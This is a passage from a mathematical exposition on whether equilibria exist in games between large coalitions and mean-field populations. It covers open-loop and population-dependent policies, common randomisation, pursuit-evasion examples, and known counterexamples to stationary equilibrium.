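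The incumbent ride-sharing company from the earlier example could keep a newcomer out by threatening to cut its fares whenever the newcomer has cars in the city. An open-loop policy can't include this threat. Normal fares earn the incumbent 1 more per car in every period, whatever the newcomer does. In an open-loop equilibrium, the incumbent therefore always charges normal fares, and the newcomer enters.

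For a given start, allowing population-dependent policies can add equilibria, as it does here, but it never removes an open-loop one. Suppose the others use open-loop policies and central player $i$ has no profitable open-loop deviation. Any population-dependent deviation by player $i$ would still produce a deterministic path. Inserting that path into the deviation gives an open-loop policy with the same payoff, so the deviation isn't profitable either. This argument doesn't extend to equilibria from every start, because an open-loop policy may prescribe poor actions at distributions that its own path never reaches. The argument also fails with shared shocks, because they make the path random.

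### An existence proof for open-loop policies

The simplest existence proof describes a coalition by its flow. Let $m_t^i(x,a)$ be the share of coalition $i$ that is in state $x$ and takes action $a$ in period $t$. If an agent's transition probabilities depend only on its own state and action, the possible flows are the non-negative solutions of

$$\sum_a m_0^i(x,a)=\mu_0^i(x),\qquad \sum_a m_{t+1}^i(x',a)=\sum_{x,a} m_t^i(x,a)\,P_t^i(x'\mid x,a).$$

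The first equation fixes the initial distribution, and the second requires the agents who arrive in a state to be the ones who act there next. Every open-loop policy produces such a flow. Conversely, one can recover a policy from a flow by division. If 30% of the coalition is at A and stays while 20% is at A and leaves, an agent at A leaves with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At a state with no agents, the policy can prescribe any action.

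The equations are linear, so the possible flows form a compact convex set, and this set doesn't depend on what the other coalitions do. The whole game therefore becomes a one-shot game in which each central player chooses a flow at the outset. If each coalition's reward in every period is continuous in all the flows and concave in its own, the total is too, and the fixed-point theorem for one-shot games gives an equilibrium without any common coin. (Quasi-concavity in every period would not be enough. On the interval from 0 to 1, $p^3$ and $-p$ are both quasi-concave, but their sum dips in the middle.)

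Each assumption supports a different step:

- If an agent's transitions depend on its own coalition's distribution, the set of flows may not be convex. Suppose a coalition puts a share $s$ of its agents at A, and an agent who then tries to leave A succeeds with probability $s$. The share that gets away is at most $s^2$. Mixing the flows for $s=0$ and $s=1$ would put half of the coalition at A and let all of that half get away, but when $s=1/2$ only a quarter can.
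- If an agent's transitions depend on a rival's distribution, holding the rival's flow fixed is no longer the same as holding its policy fixed. A coalition that blocks a bridge changes where the rival's agents end up, even though their policy stays the same. An equilibrium in flows then tests the wrong deviations.
- Without continuity, a best response may not exist. If a coalition wins a prize by having more agents at a site than its rival, and agents are costly to send, it wants a share just above the rival's, and there is no smallest such share.
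- Without concavity, the set of best responses may not be convex, which is what goes wrong in the two-site game.

Guan and colleagues prove a related theorem for zero-sum games with population-dependent policies. They also require each agent's transitions to depend only on its own state and action, and the reward to be concave in the maximising team's distribution and convex in the minimising team's. The lower and upper values are then equal. They prove this by working backwards to show that the value function has the same concave-convex shape at every stage. The proof needs the transitions to be linear so that if a team can get from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ and from $\nu$ to $\nu'$, it can also get from the average of $\mu$ and $\nu$ to the average of $\mu'$ and $\nu'$.

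Under these conditions, letting policies react to the distributions doesn't change the payoff either team can guarantee from a given start. This is because an open-loop equilibrium exists, it remains an equilibrium when policies may depend on the distributions, and all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoff.

### The two-site game in two stages

The two-site game violates the concavity condition because the evader's payoff $(p-q)^2$ is convex in $p$. With open-loop policies and no common coin, the game has no equilibrium even if one coalition moves first, because the central players still choose only two numbers, $p$ and $q$. It does have an equilibrium if the second coalition's policy can react to the first move.

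Suppose the evader moves first and the pursuing central player sees $p$ before choosing $q$. The pursuer's best response is the rule $q(p)=p$, which keeps the evader's payoff at 0 for every $p$. The evader can't gain by changing $p$, so this rule forms an equilibrium with every $p$, and neither player needs to randomize.

Now suppose the pursuers move first, and the evading central player chooses a rule $p(q)$. If this rule is continuous, then by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem $p(q)=q$ for some $q$ between 0 and 1. (In one dimension this follows from the intermediate value theorem, because $p(q)-q$ is at least 0 at $q=0$ and at most 0 at $q=1$.) The pursuing central player chooses this $q$ and loses nothing. But the evading central player could then get at least 1/4 by sending all the evaders to the site with fewer pursuers. A continuous rule is therefore never part of an equilibrium.

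Making the rule very steep doesn't help. Suppose the evaders all go to A when $q$ is below 0.499, all go to B when it is above 0.501, and switch gradually in between. If the pursuers split evenly, so do the evaders, and the evader gets 0. Exploitability is at least 1/4 for any continuous rule the evader uses, because the pursuer can reduce the evader's payoff to 0, while the evader can get at least 1/4 against any $q$.

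One can find all the equilibrium rules that don't use a common coin. In equilibrium the evader must respond optimally to the $q$ that the pursuer actually chooses, so it receives $\max(q,1-q)^2$. The pursuer can limit its loss to 1/4 by choosing $q=1/2$, so it must choose exactly that, and the evaders must then all go to the same site. The pursuer must also be unable to do better at any other $q$, which means

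$$|p(q)-q|\ge \tfrac12\qquad\text{for every } q.$$

This requires $p(q)\ge q+1/2$ for $q$ below 1/2 and $p(q)\le q-1/2$ for $q$ above 1/2. Every equilibrium rule therefore jumps from 1 to 0 as $q$ passes 1/2.

The rule "0 if $q$ is at least 1/2, otherwise 1" satisfies this condition and is a best response to every $q$, so it remains optimal if the pursuers make an unexpected move. The rule "$q+1/2$ if $q$ is below 1/2, otherwise $q-1/2$" also gives an equilibrium, but only from the start of the game. If 80% of the pursuers went to A by mistake, this rule would send 30% of the evaders to A, for a payoff of 0.25, whereas sending all of them to B would give 0.64.

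| Order of moves | Equilibrium without a common coin | Evader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | none | – |
| Evaders first, pursuers see $p$ | $q(p)=p$, with any $p$ | 0 |
| Pursuers first, evaders see $q$ | $q=1/2$, with a rule that jumps at 1/2 | 1/4 |

The payoffs 0 and 1/4 are the lower and upper values of the simultaneous game. The order of moves determines which one the evader gets.

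With common randomisation, the evader's central player can avoid the jump by ignoring $q$ and tossing the same fair coin as in the simultaneous game. This is an equilibrium from the start if the pursuers split evenly, although the coin isn't a best response to every $q$. At $q=0.8$, it gives the evader 0.34 on average, whereas the best response gives 0.64.

### A gap that the transitions create

In the two-site game, the convexity is in the reward. A two-stage example from Guan and colleagues has a linear reward and still lacks an equilibrium without common randomisation. A Blue team with 60% of all agents faces a Red team with the other 40% on a network of two nodes. Both teams move twice, and Blue's final payoff is the share of its own agents at node 2. Red's position affects this payoff only by changing how easily Blue's agents move. At the start, 96% of Blue and 4% of Red are at node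 1.

Define Blue's advantage at a node as 0.6 times the share of Blue there minus 0.4 times the share of Red there. Let $a$ be the advantage at node 1 and $b$ the advantage at node 2, so that $a+b=0.2$. A Blue agent can choose between two actions:

| Agent's current node | Probability of being at node 2 next with the first action | With the second action |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | $(1-a)/2$ | $(1+0.3a)/2$ |
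| Node 2 | $(1+b)/2$ | $(1-0.3b)/2$ |

In the final move, Red can no longer influence the outcome, because these probabilities depend on where the teams already are. Blue's central player picks the better action at each node. Which action is better depends on the signs of $a$ and $b$, so Blue's policy has to react to Red's distribution.

In the first move, Blue can bring its share at node 1 to anything between 41.7% and 77.6%, and Red can bring its own to anything between 31.6% and 55.5%. Assuming optimal play in the final move, one can calculate Blue's payoff directly:

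| Blue's share at node 1 | Red at 31.6% | Red at 41.0% | Red at 55.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **41.7%** | 0.5299 | 0.5385 | 0.5518 |
| **60.0%** | 0.5230 | 0.5184 | 0.5248 |
| **77.6%** | 0.5442 | 0.5385 | 0.5298 |

If Blue must commit first, its best choice is 41.7%. Red then chooses 31.6%, and Blue gets 0.5299. If Red must commit first, it chooses 41.0%, where Blue does equally well at either extreme and gets 0.5385. Guan and colleagues computed both values numerically, dividing the range of each team's distribution into 500 bins, and obtained a lower value of 0.5298 and an upper value of 0.5384. These differ from the direct calculation only in the last digit, so the gap between the lower and upper values doesn't come from the binning.

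The middle row of the table shows the reason for the gap. Against each of Red's choices, Blue does worse at 60% than at either extreme, because its payoff after the first move is convex in its own share. Roughly, Blue's agents move more successfully where they outnumber Red's by more, so Blue does better by concentrating at either node than by spreading out. As Red's share at node 1 rises past 41%, Blue's best response jumps from 77.6% to 41.7%. Blue's position is similar to the evader's in the two-site game.

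Common randomization closes this gap too. Suppose Blue's central player aims for 41.7% with probability 0.4 and for 77.6% with probability 0.6, and Red can't see which it has chosen. Blue's expected payoff is then about 0.5385 whatever Red does. Red can hold Blue to the same amount by choosing 41.0%, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

The final reward is linear in Blue's distribution and doesn't depend on Red's, so it satisfies the curvature condition in Guan and colleagues' theorem. The other condition fails because an agent's transitions depend on both teams' distributions. Guan and colleagues leave more general conditions under which the values agree to future work.

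### Why backward induction settles zero-sum games

With common randomisation, every two-player zero-sum game of this kind with finitely many stages has an equilibrium from every start, provided that rewards and transition probabilities are continuous. Let $v_{t+1}(\mu)$ be the value of the game from stage $t+1$ onwards when the distributions are $\mu$. At stage $t$, the central players choose decision rules $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which determine the reward $r_t$ and the next distributions $F_t(\mu,\alpha,\beta)$. Then

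$$v_t(\mu)=\operatorname{val}\Big[\,r_t(\mu,\alpha,\beta)+v_{t+1}\big(F_t(\mu,\alpha,\beta)\big)\Big],$$

where "val" is the value of this one-shot game when both central players may choose their decision rules at random. By Glicksberg's theorem, the value exists if the expression in brackets is continuous in $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

To repeat the argument at stage $t-1$, and so work back from the last stage to the first, one also has to show that $v_t$ is continuous. A small change in $\mu$ changes every payoff in the one-shot game by at most some small $\varepsilon$. If a central player keeps its old optimal policy, its guaranteed payoff therefore falls by at most $\varepsilon$. The same holds for its opponent, so the value changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

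A central player may have several optimal rules at the same $\mu$, and the rule it uses may jump as $\mu$ changes, as the evader's does at $q=1/2$. This causes no difficulty in a zero-sum game, because when one player is indifferent between two rules, the other is too. At $q=1/2$, for example, the pursuer loses 1/4 whether the evaders all go to A or all go to B, so the choice doesn't affect the earlier stages.

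### Why it may fail in other games

If players' interests are not directly opposed, one player can be indifferent between choices that matter a lot to another. Suppose coalition 1 moves first and puts a share $s$ of its agents at A. Coalition 2 sees $s$ and puts a share $p$ of its own agents at A. Coalition 1 receives $p-s$, and coalition 2 receives $(2s-1)p$.

Coalition 2 chooses $p=1$ if $s$ is above 1/2 and $p=0$ if it is below. At $s=1/2$ it is indifferent. If it chooses $p=1$ there, coalition 1's best choice is $s=1/2$, which gives it a payoff of 1/2. If it chooses any smaller $p$, coalition 1 wants $s$ to be as close to 1/2 as possible while staying above it, so no best choice exists. Backward induction therefore works only if coalition 2 breaks the tie in favour of coalition 1.

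When several coalitions move simultaneously at the first stage, one would have to break such ties in a way that suits all of them. The last stage may also have several equilibria with different payoffs. As the distributions change, one of these equilibria may disappear, and play then has to jump to another. The payoffs at the earlier stage are then discontinuous, and Glicksberg's theorem no longer applies.

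In 1995 Christopher Harris, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson showed that this problem can leave a game with no subgame-perfect equilibrium, that is, no strategy profile that is an equilibrium after every possible history. Their example is a simple dynamic game with continuous payoffs, and it has no such equilibrium even in mixed strategies. They also proved that such an equilibrium exists, in their example and in a large class of similar games, if all players can observe a public random signal.

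The public signal lets coalitions keep coordinating in the limit of finite approximations. Suppose a first mover can choose only among finitely many values of $s$ and randomises between 0.49 and 0.51. Two other coalitions want to be at the same site as each other. They could both go to A after seeing 0.49 and both go to B after seeing 0.51, using the first mover's choice as a shared coin flip. On a finer grid, the two values might be 0.499 and 0.501. In the limit both become 0.5, so the other coalitions can no longer tell them apart and need the public signal to coordinate their choices.

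The evader needs a coin that its own agents can see and the pursuers can't, whereas here the central players of different coalitions need to see the same public signal. Subramanian and colleagues suggest letting a team's agents randomise jointly in their model by adding a common random variable to each agent's state. But all teams observe the distribution of states, so the variable becomes a public signal unless that distribution excludes it. It could then help coalitions coordinate but wouldn't hide the evaders from the pursuers.

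The theorem of Harris, Reny and Robson applies to infinite coalitions without shared shocks if rewards and transitions are continuous and the central players can observe one another's past decision rules. It allows policies to depend on the whole history of play and on the public signals, so it doesn't establish that an equilibrium exists in policies that use only the date and the current distributions, as the mean-field Markov perfect equilibrium of Subramanian and colleagues requires. Their approximation theorem for infinite teams assumes that such an equilibrium exists, and that each team's total cost changes at most in proportion to a change in the distributions. If coalition 2 breaks the tie in the example above in favour of coalition 1, an equilibrium exists from every start, but coalition 1's payoff jumps at $s=1/2$, which violates the second assumption.

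Finite coalitions avoid the problem if their central players can use common randomisation. With finitely many agents and states, there are only finitely many lists $z$ of distributions. Let $V^k_{t+1}(z')$ be what coalition $k$ expects from the next stage onwards when the list is $z'$. At stage $t$, its central player maximises the current reward plus

$$\sum_{z'} Q(z'\mid z,\gamma)\,V^k_{t+1}(z'),$$

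where $\gamma$ contains all the decision rules and $Q$ is the probability of the next list. These probabilities are polynomials in the decision rules, so the payoff is continuous however irregular $V^k_{t+1}$ may be. Glicksberg's theorem gives an equilibrium at each $z$, and one can choose any of them before going back another stage. Every such game with finitely many stages therefore has a mean-field Markov perfect equilibrium with common randomisation, whether or not it is zero-sum.

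The randomness of a finite coalition smooths out the jumps. If 100 agents aim for a share of 1/2, their actual share is sometimes above and sometimes below it, and a small change in the decision rule only slightly changes how often it lands on each side. In an infinite coalition, the next distribution is certain, so an arbitrarily small change in the rule can move it from one side of a jump to the other.

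### Population-dependent policies with negligible agents

In a mean-field game, one player's deviation doesn't change the population distributions, so the other players have nothing to react to. If the initial distributions are given and there are no shared shocks, any population-dependent equilibrium becomes an open-loop one when the predicted path of the distributions is substituted into its policies.

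Open-loop equilibria are also much easier to obtain here. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* proves existence for finitely many states, actions and stages, assuming little more than that rewards and transitions are continuous in the population's distribution. The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to flows. It needs no concavity condition because an individual agent takes the population's path as fixed, which makes its payoff linear in its own flow. Fixing the path also keeps the agent's set of possible flows convex, even when transitions depend on the distributions.

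*Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games under Model Uncertainty* (Langner, Neufeld and Park, 2024) extends this kind of result to agents who don't know the transition probabilities exactly. Each agent considers a set of transition probabilities possible and maximises its worst-case expected reward. The sets must be convex and compact and vary continuously with the population's distribution. The proof maps each candidate flow to the set of flows that put weight only on optimal actions and have the state distributions that worst-case transitions would produce. Kakutani's theorem again gives a fixed point. The policies are open-loop, and every agent treats the population's path as given, even when considering which transition probabilities would be worst.

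Population-dependent policies matter when one wants a single policy for every starting distribution, or when nobody can predict how the distribution will evolve. They also make it possible to evaluate an agent's prospects from the current distribution. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* shows that an agent's state, action and policy, together with the current distribution, do not generally determine the value of that action. The same distribution today can lead to different ones tomorrow under different population policies. But once one specifies how the population behaves at every distribution, today's distribution determines all later ones.

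Such a policy may have to be discontinuous even with negligible agents. Suppose a share $s$ of drivers currently use an app, and each driver decides whether to use it next month. A driver who does so receives

$$2s+\theta-\tfrac32,$$

where $\theta$ is the share of drivers who use it next month, and a driver who doesn't receives 0. It is an equilibrium for everybody to use the app if $s$ is at least 1/4, and for nobody to use it if $s$ is at most 3/4. Between these values there is a third equilibrium, with $\theta=3/2-2s$, in which drivers are indifferent.

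A population-dependent equilibrium policy specifies $\theta$ for every $s$, and it must give $\theta=0$ when $s$ is below 1/4 and $\theta=1$ when $s$ is above 3/4. The third equilibrium can't connect these values continuously, because its $\theta$ falls from 1 to 0 as $s$ rises. The policy therefore has to jump somewhere, even though the payoffs are continuous and each starting distribution has an equilibrium.

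Jumps of this kind make it hard to prove existence by taking limits of finite games. In a later version of their paper, Langner and colleagues compare their results with related work in which policies may depend on the population's distribution. That work mainly concerns discounted games that never end, with stationary policies, which don't depend on the date. It proves that an exact equilibrium exists for every finite number of agents from two upwards. If the equilibrium policies converge uniformly as the number of agents grows, to a limit that is continuous in the distribution, that limit is an equilibrium of the mean-field game. The work proves existence for the mean-field game itself only under the further condition that the finite-agent equilibrium policies are uniformly equicontinuous.

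Equicontinuity means that a single bound on steepness applies to all the policies. For any tolerance, there must be a distance, independent of the number of agents, such that two distributions closer than this give action probabilities within the tolerance of each other. Policies that fall from 1 to 0 over an interval of width $1/N$ violate this condition. Each is continuous, but they become steeper as $N$ grows, and their limit has a jump. If the policies are equicontinuous, some subsequence converges uniformly to a continuous policy, as the limit theorem requires.

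The condition thus excludes games like the app example, in which no equilibrium policy is continuous. It is also hard to check in advance, because it restricts the equilibrium policies rather than the rewards or transition probabilities used to compute them.

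## Does a stationary equilibrium exist over an infinite horizon?

A stationary policy depends on the agent's own state and the current distributions, but not on the date or past play. If rewards are discounted and central players may randomise for their whole coalition, a stationary equilibrium exists between finite coalitions. One also exists between two infinite coalitions with opposed interests. For other games between infinite coalitions, the known existence theorems require randomness in the next distributions that is usually missing. Some closely related games have no stationary equilibrium.

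With finitely many stages, one can work backwards from the last. An infinite horizon has no last stage, so one has to find today's equilibrium choices and the future payoffs they depend on at the same time.

### The stage game

Shao and colleagues break the infinite game into one-shot games. Fix a policy profile $\bar\pi$ and today's list of distributions $\mu$. In the stage game, each central player chooses a decision rule for today only, possibly at random, and from tomorrow on everybody follows $\bar\pi$. If the chosen rules are $\bar a=(\bar a^1,\dots,\bar a^m)$, coalition $i$ receives

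$$\bar Q^i_{\bar\pi}(\mu,\bar a)=\bar r^i(\mu,\bar a)+\gamma\,\bar v^i\big(F(\mu,\bar a),\bar\pi\big),$$

where $F(\mu,\bar a)$ is tomorrow's list and $\bar v^i$ is the total that coalition $i$ expects from then on. Shao and colleagues state that $\bar\pi$ is an equilibrium from every start if and only if, at every $\mu$, the choices it prescribes are a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

If a central player can gain in the stage game at some $\mu$, it can also gain in the whole game by using the better rule whenever the distributions equal $\mu$. Conversely, suppose that no central player can gain in any stage game. Then a player gains nothing by deviating for one period. It also gains nothing by deviating for $n$ periods, because it loses nothing by dropping the last period of the deviation, then the one before it, and so on. A player that deviates forever could gain only from what happens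 after period $n$, and discounting makes this gain arbitrarily small when $n$ is large.

The earlier example of the two ride-sharing companies shows how the test works. In this profile, the incumbent cuts fares whenever the newcomer has cars in the city, and the newcomer stays out and withdraws any cars it has there. Let $\gamma=0.9$. When the newcomer has no cars in the city ($e=0$), the incumbent expects $2/(1-0.9)=20$. The newcomer would lose 0.9 per car by entering, so the profile passes the test. At $e=1$, the newcomer withdraws its cars whatever the fares are. The incumbent gets $0+0.9\cdot 20=18$ with reduced fares and $1+0.9\cdot 20=19$ with normal ones, so the profile fails.

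This result can be used to check whether a profile is an equilibrium, but it doesn't prove that an equilibrium exists. The stage-game payoffs include $\bar v^i(\cdot,\bar\pi)$, which depends on the profile one is looking for. One could guess the future payoffs and solve every stage game, but the solutions would usually yield payoffs different from the guess. The survey of earlier work in *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel, 2024) describes two ways to resolve this circular dependence. The first is to find a fixed point among policies, and the second is to find one among functions that assign payoffs to states.

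### Finite coalitions

In a stochastic game, the players' actions influence a changing state. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, motivates such games with firms that compete for a market and revise their strategies periodically. He and Masayuki Takahashi independently proved that a discounted stochastic game with finitely many states has a stationary equilibrium. When the coalitions are finite, there are finitely many possible lists of distributions, so the game has finitely many states.

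The condition on actions needs more care. Saldi and colleagues describe Fink's theorem as covering finite action sets, but a central player's action is a decision rule, and there is a continuum of these. "Leave A with probability 0.5" and "leave A with probability 0.51" are different actions. The theorem still holds, because its proof works for decision rules too:

1. A stationary policy assigns to each list $z$ a probability distribution over decision rules. These policies form a compact convex set.
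2. In the formulas of Subramanian and colleagues, the probabilities of the next list come from products of multinomial distributions. They are polynomials in the decision rules and therefore continuous. For any profile, the coalitions' expected totals solve a finite system of linear equations, and the solution varies continuously with the policies.
3. When the others' policies are fixed, a policy is a best response at every start if and only if it uses only optimal decision rules at each $z$. Mixing two such policies at each $z$ gives another one, so the set of best responses is convex.
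4. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point, which is a stationary equilibrium.

The first step allows a central player to choose its decision rule at random, which means the coalition uses common randomisation. Common randomisation is necessary in general, because the two-site game fits this model and has no equilibrium when there are two or more evaders and only private randomisation is allowed. Because the payoffs are polynomials in the decision rule, a common signal with finitely many values is always enough.

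Discounting is also necessary. Suppose a player wins only if it stays at a site forever. If it leaves with any positive probability in each period, it eventually leaves and loses, so its payoff jumps when that probability reaches 0, and the second step of the proof fails. *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019) gives an example with finitely many states and two players, each of whom wants play to remain within a certain set of states forever. The game has stationary $\varepsilon$-equilibria but no stationary equilibrium.

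### Rounding the distributions

Infinite coalitions have a continuum of possible distributions. To compute an equilibrium, Shao and colleagues replace these distributions and the decision rules with finite grids. After each period, they round the new distribution to the nearest grid point. The rounded game has finitely many states and actions, so they can apply Fink's theorem directly to show that an equilibrium exists. As before, central players may randomise over decision rules.

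Even a coarse grid gives a large game. In one of their examples, two coalitions move among three positions, and each agent can go left, stay or go right. Rounding all shares and probabilities to multiples of 0.1 would give each coalition 66 distributions and 287,496 decision rules, and the game would have 4,356 pairs of distributions.

An equilibrium of the rounded game may not be close to any equilibrium of the original. Suppose at most 4% of a coalition can cross a bridge in each period. If shares are rounded to multiples of 0.1, rounding returns the coalition to its old distribution every period, so nobody ever crosses. In the original game, everyone could cross in 25 periods. A finer grid solves this problem, but in some games the equilibria of the rounded versions don't approach an equilibrium of the original however fine the grid is.

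Shao and colleagues bound the error that rounding causes in the payoffs they compute with Nash Q-learning. To do so, they assume that the original game has a unique deterministic profile that gives every central player its highest possible payoff in every stage game. They therefore assume that an equilibrium exists instead of proving it. Their assumption also excludes games like the two-site game, in which one side's best outcome is the other's worst.

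### Zero-sum games with infinite coalitions

When two infinite coalitions have opposed interests, one can do without a grid. Let $v(\mu)$ be a guess at the value of the game from $\mu$ onwards, and improve it with

$$(Tv)(\mu)=\operatorname{val}\Big[\bar r(\mu,\bar a^1,\bar a^2)+\gamma\,v\big(F(\mu,\bar a^1,\bar a^2)\big)\Big],$$

where "val" is the value of the one-shot game with common randomisation. If rewards and transition probabilities are continuous, $T$ turns continuous functions into continuous functions. If two guesses differ by at most $c$ everywhere, the improved guesses differ by at most $\gamma c$. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated improvement therefore converges to a single function $v^*$ with $Tv^*=v^*$. Optimal choices in the stage games with future values $v^*$ form a stationary equilibrium.

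For example, if the two coalitions play the two-site game from scratch in every period and $\gamma=0.9$, the value satisfies $v=1/4+0.9v$, so $v=2.5$. Iterating this equation from a guess of 0 gives 0.25, 0.475 and 0.6775, and each step reduces the remaining error by a tenth.

Saldi and colleagues state the general result for zero-sum games with continuous rewards and "weakly continuous" transitions. Weak continuity means that the expected value of every continuous function of the next state varies continuously with the current state and actions. A mean field that moves by a continuous deterministic rule satisfies this condition. Saldi and colleagues also state that the optimal policies are deterministic, which can't be true in general, because the evader and the pursuer both have to randomise if they play their matrix game in every period.

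This method relies on a zero-sum stage game having one value, so it doesn't work for other games. Their stage games may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so there is no single improved guess. These payoffs may also jump as $\mu$ changes, as they can with finitely many stages.

### Other games with a continuum of distributions

Fink's approach has a different problem when there is a continuum of states. Suppose two coalitions each receive 1 if they go to the same site and 0 otherwise. Both observe the same share, such as the fraction of a third coalition at A, and go to A if its $k$-th decimal digit is even and to B if it is odd. They always meet, whatever the value of $k$. As $k$ grows, the digit changes over shorter and shorter intervals, so on any fixed interval of shares each coalition goes to A close to half of the time. The natural limit is a policy that chooses A with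 probability 1/2 at every share. But two coalitions that randomize independently meet only half of the time, so the payoff drops from 1 to 1/2 in the limit.

In 1992, Andrzej Nowak and T. E. S. Raghavan proved that a large class of discounted games has stationary correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate using a public random signal. Their result requires the transitions to be absolutely continuous with respect to one fixed probability measure on the states. This means that any set of states with probability zero under that measure also has probability zero as tomorrow's state, whatever today's state and actions are.

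Jean-François Mertens and T. Parthasarathy proved that equilibria exist if policies may depend on the whole history. Their theorem does not require absolute continuity, but a small change in actions must have only a small effect on the probability of every set of next states. Infinite coalitions usually violate this condition. For example, if a central player sends 50.01% of its agents to B instead of 50%, the probability that exactly half of them arrive there falls from 1 to 0.

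Harris, Reny and Robson's example of a two-stage game with no subgame-perfect equilibrium shows that the condition matters. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, points out that this example lies outside the usual stochastic-game models for the same reason: the players have infinitely many actions, and the transitions don't vary continuously enough with them.

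One can still obtain approximate equilibria that depend on history. With a public signal, and under the conditions given earlier, the theorem of Harris, Reny and Robson gives an equilibrium of the first $n$ periods. Suppose the players follow this equilibrium and then continue in any way. A deviating player can gain only from what happens after period $n$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this gain is at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.9$, 66 periods bring this bound below 0.01. These policies depend on the date and on past choices, so they aren't stationary.

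### A deterministic game without a stationary equilibrium

Levy constructed a game with finitely many players, two actions and deterministic transitions that has no stationary equilibrium. The players take turns. The state consists of the number of the player whose turn it is and an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs. Only the first sign affects the current player's options:

| First sign | Choosing L | Choosing R |
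|---|---|---|
| **+** | the game continues | the game ends, and the player gets 0.3 |
| **−** | the game ends, and the player gets 0.7 | the game continues |

If the game continues, the first sign drops off and the next player sees the rest of the sequence. The player who has just moved then gets a present value of 1 if the next player chooses L and 0 if they choose R. Each player moves again only after many turns, so later rounds hardly affect its choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, 58 players are enough.

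A player wants to match the next player's likely choice, L or R, when the sign is plus, and to choose the opposite when the sign is minus. Under a stationary policy, each day's choice therefore has to depend on the next day's, without end.

To see why this fails, suppose fair coin tosses determine the signs. Let $u$ be the probability that the current player's choice is uncertain, beyond a small chance of error. The choice can be uncertain only if the next player's choice is too, and for at most one of the two possible first signs, because the next player's probability of choosing L can't be close to both 0.3 and 0.7. Therefore $u\le u/2$, so $u=0$, and almost every sequence of signs leads to a practically certain choice.

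Changing a single sign reverses this choice, which means that half of all sequences must lead to L. But swapping two signs changes either none or two of them and therefore leaves the choice as it was. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, any event that depends on independent coin tosses, and that doesn't change when one reorders finitely many of them, has probability 0 or 1. The probability of L can't also be 1/2, so no stationary equilibrium exists. (The argument requires policies to be measurable, since otherwise expected payoffs have no meaning.)

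The game also has no stationary $\varepsilon$-equilibrium when $\varepsilon$ is small. Rounding its states to a grid gives games that have stationary equilibria by Fink's theorem, but none of these equilibria can therefore be an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the original game from every initial state. Adding a public signal does not restore existence, and letting policies depend on the date does not either, if they must remain optimal from every date and state.

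Remembering the past does help. Suppose the first player is told to play L, and each later player is told to repeat the action prescribed to the previous player if the sign that dropped off was plus, and to take the opposite action if it was minus. Each player's action is then a best response to the next player's. These policies need only one bit of memory, to record the last prescribed action, but the state of the game doesn't contain this bit.

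### Can noise restore existence?

Absolute continuity rules out transitions like those in Levy's game, and Levy notes that stationary $\varepsilon$-equilibria exist under this condition. Saldi and colleagues construct such equilibria explicitly under setwise continuity, which requires the probability of every set of next states to vary continuously with the current state and actions. Setwise continuity implies absolute continuity, because a weighted average of the transition probabilities at a countable dense set of states and actions can serve as the fixed measure. If rewards are also continuous and the action sets are compact, for any given start, the equilibria of sufficiently fine rounded games are $\varepsilon$-equilibria of the original game.

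A deterministic mean field satisfies neither condition, except in special cases. It puts all the probability for tomorrow's list on a single point. A fixed probability measure can give positive weight to at most countably many points, but the coalitions can usually reach a continuum of them. Setwise continuity fails because a slight change in today's distributions or decision rules moves all the probability from one point to another. The theorem of Mertens and Parthasarathy does not apply for the same reason.

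Shared shocks can remove this obstacle, but only if they spread the distributions out in every direction.

| Shared shock | Tomorrow's list, given today's choices | Absolute continuity |
|---|---|---|
| none | one point | usually fails |
| a coin toss, such as storm or no storm | one of two points | usually fails |
| one continuous variable, such as wind speed | a point on a curve | usually fails if the list has two or more dimensions |
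| a separate continuous shock to every independent share | a point in a full-dimensional region | can hold |

In the example with two coalitions in four rooms of 25 cells, the list has 198 independent shares, so the shocks would need at least 198 dimensions. They must also add randomness when some shares are zero. For example, a storm that strands a random fraction of the cars at A adds no randomness if there are no cars at A.

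Very small shocks can be enough. Suppose the share that arrives at B is uniformly distributed within one percentage point of the central player's target. If the target changes from 50% to 50.01%, the probability of any set of outcomes changes by at most half a percentage point, whereas without the shock it could change from 0 to 1.

Even absolute continuity doesn't guarantee an exact stationary equilibrium. Levy's 2013 article included a second example meant to show this, but Andrew McLennan found an error in it. The deterministic example was unaffected. Levy and McLennan (2015) explain in their *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"* that a topological obstacle prevents a repair along the original lines, and they present a new example with eight players.

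In the new game, the state is a number $t$ between 0 and 1. In each period, the game either ends or moves to a random point between $t$ and 1. Let $W(t)$ be the pair of expected payoffs to two of the players, C and D, from $t$ onwards. In a stationary equilibrium, the other players' reactions to $W(t)$ would push it further from zero as $t$ rises. But $W$ has to reach zero at $t=1$, where the game ends, and it can't be zero throughout, because C or D receives a non-zero payoff in every state. The game therefore has no stationary equilibrium.

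The argument fails where the reacting players are indifferent, so Levy and McLennan let one payoff parameter vary with $t$ as erratically as a Brownian path, which is continuous but nowhere differentiable. $W$ is an integral and therefore differentiable at almost every $t$, so it almost never equals the values at which those players would be indifferent. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) adds that requiring equilibrium only from one suitably chosen random start doesn't help, because a stationary equilibrium from that start would imply one from every start.

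Other kinds of noise do give exact equilibria. John Duggan proved in 2012 that a stationary equilibrium exists if part of the state is continuous noise that the previous state and actions don't directly affect. Wei He and Yeneng Sun later generalised this result. Roughly, they require the next state to include continuous noise whose distribution, given the rest of that state, doesn't depend on the current state and actions. This noise can act as a public signal. Both theorems also require the rest of the state to respond smoothly to actions, so adding a public signal to a deterministic mean field isn't enough. For infinite coalitions, one would need both shared shocks that smooth the distributions and a suitable source of independent public noise.

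### Do the counterexamples apply to mean-field type games?

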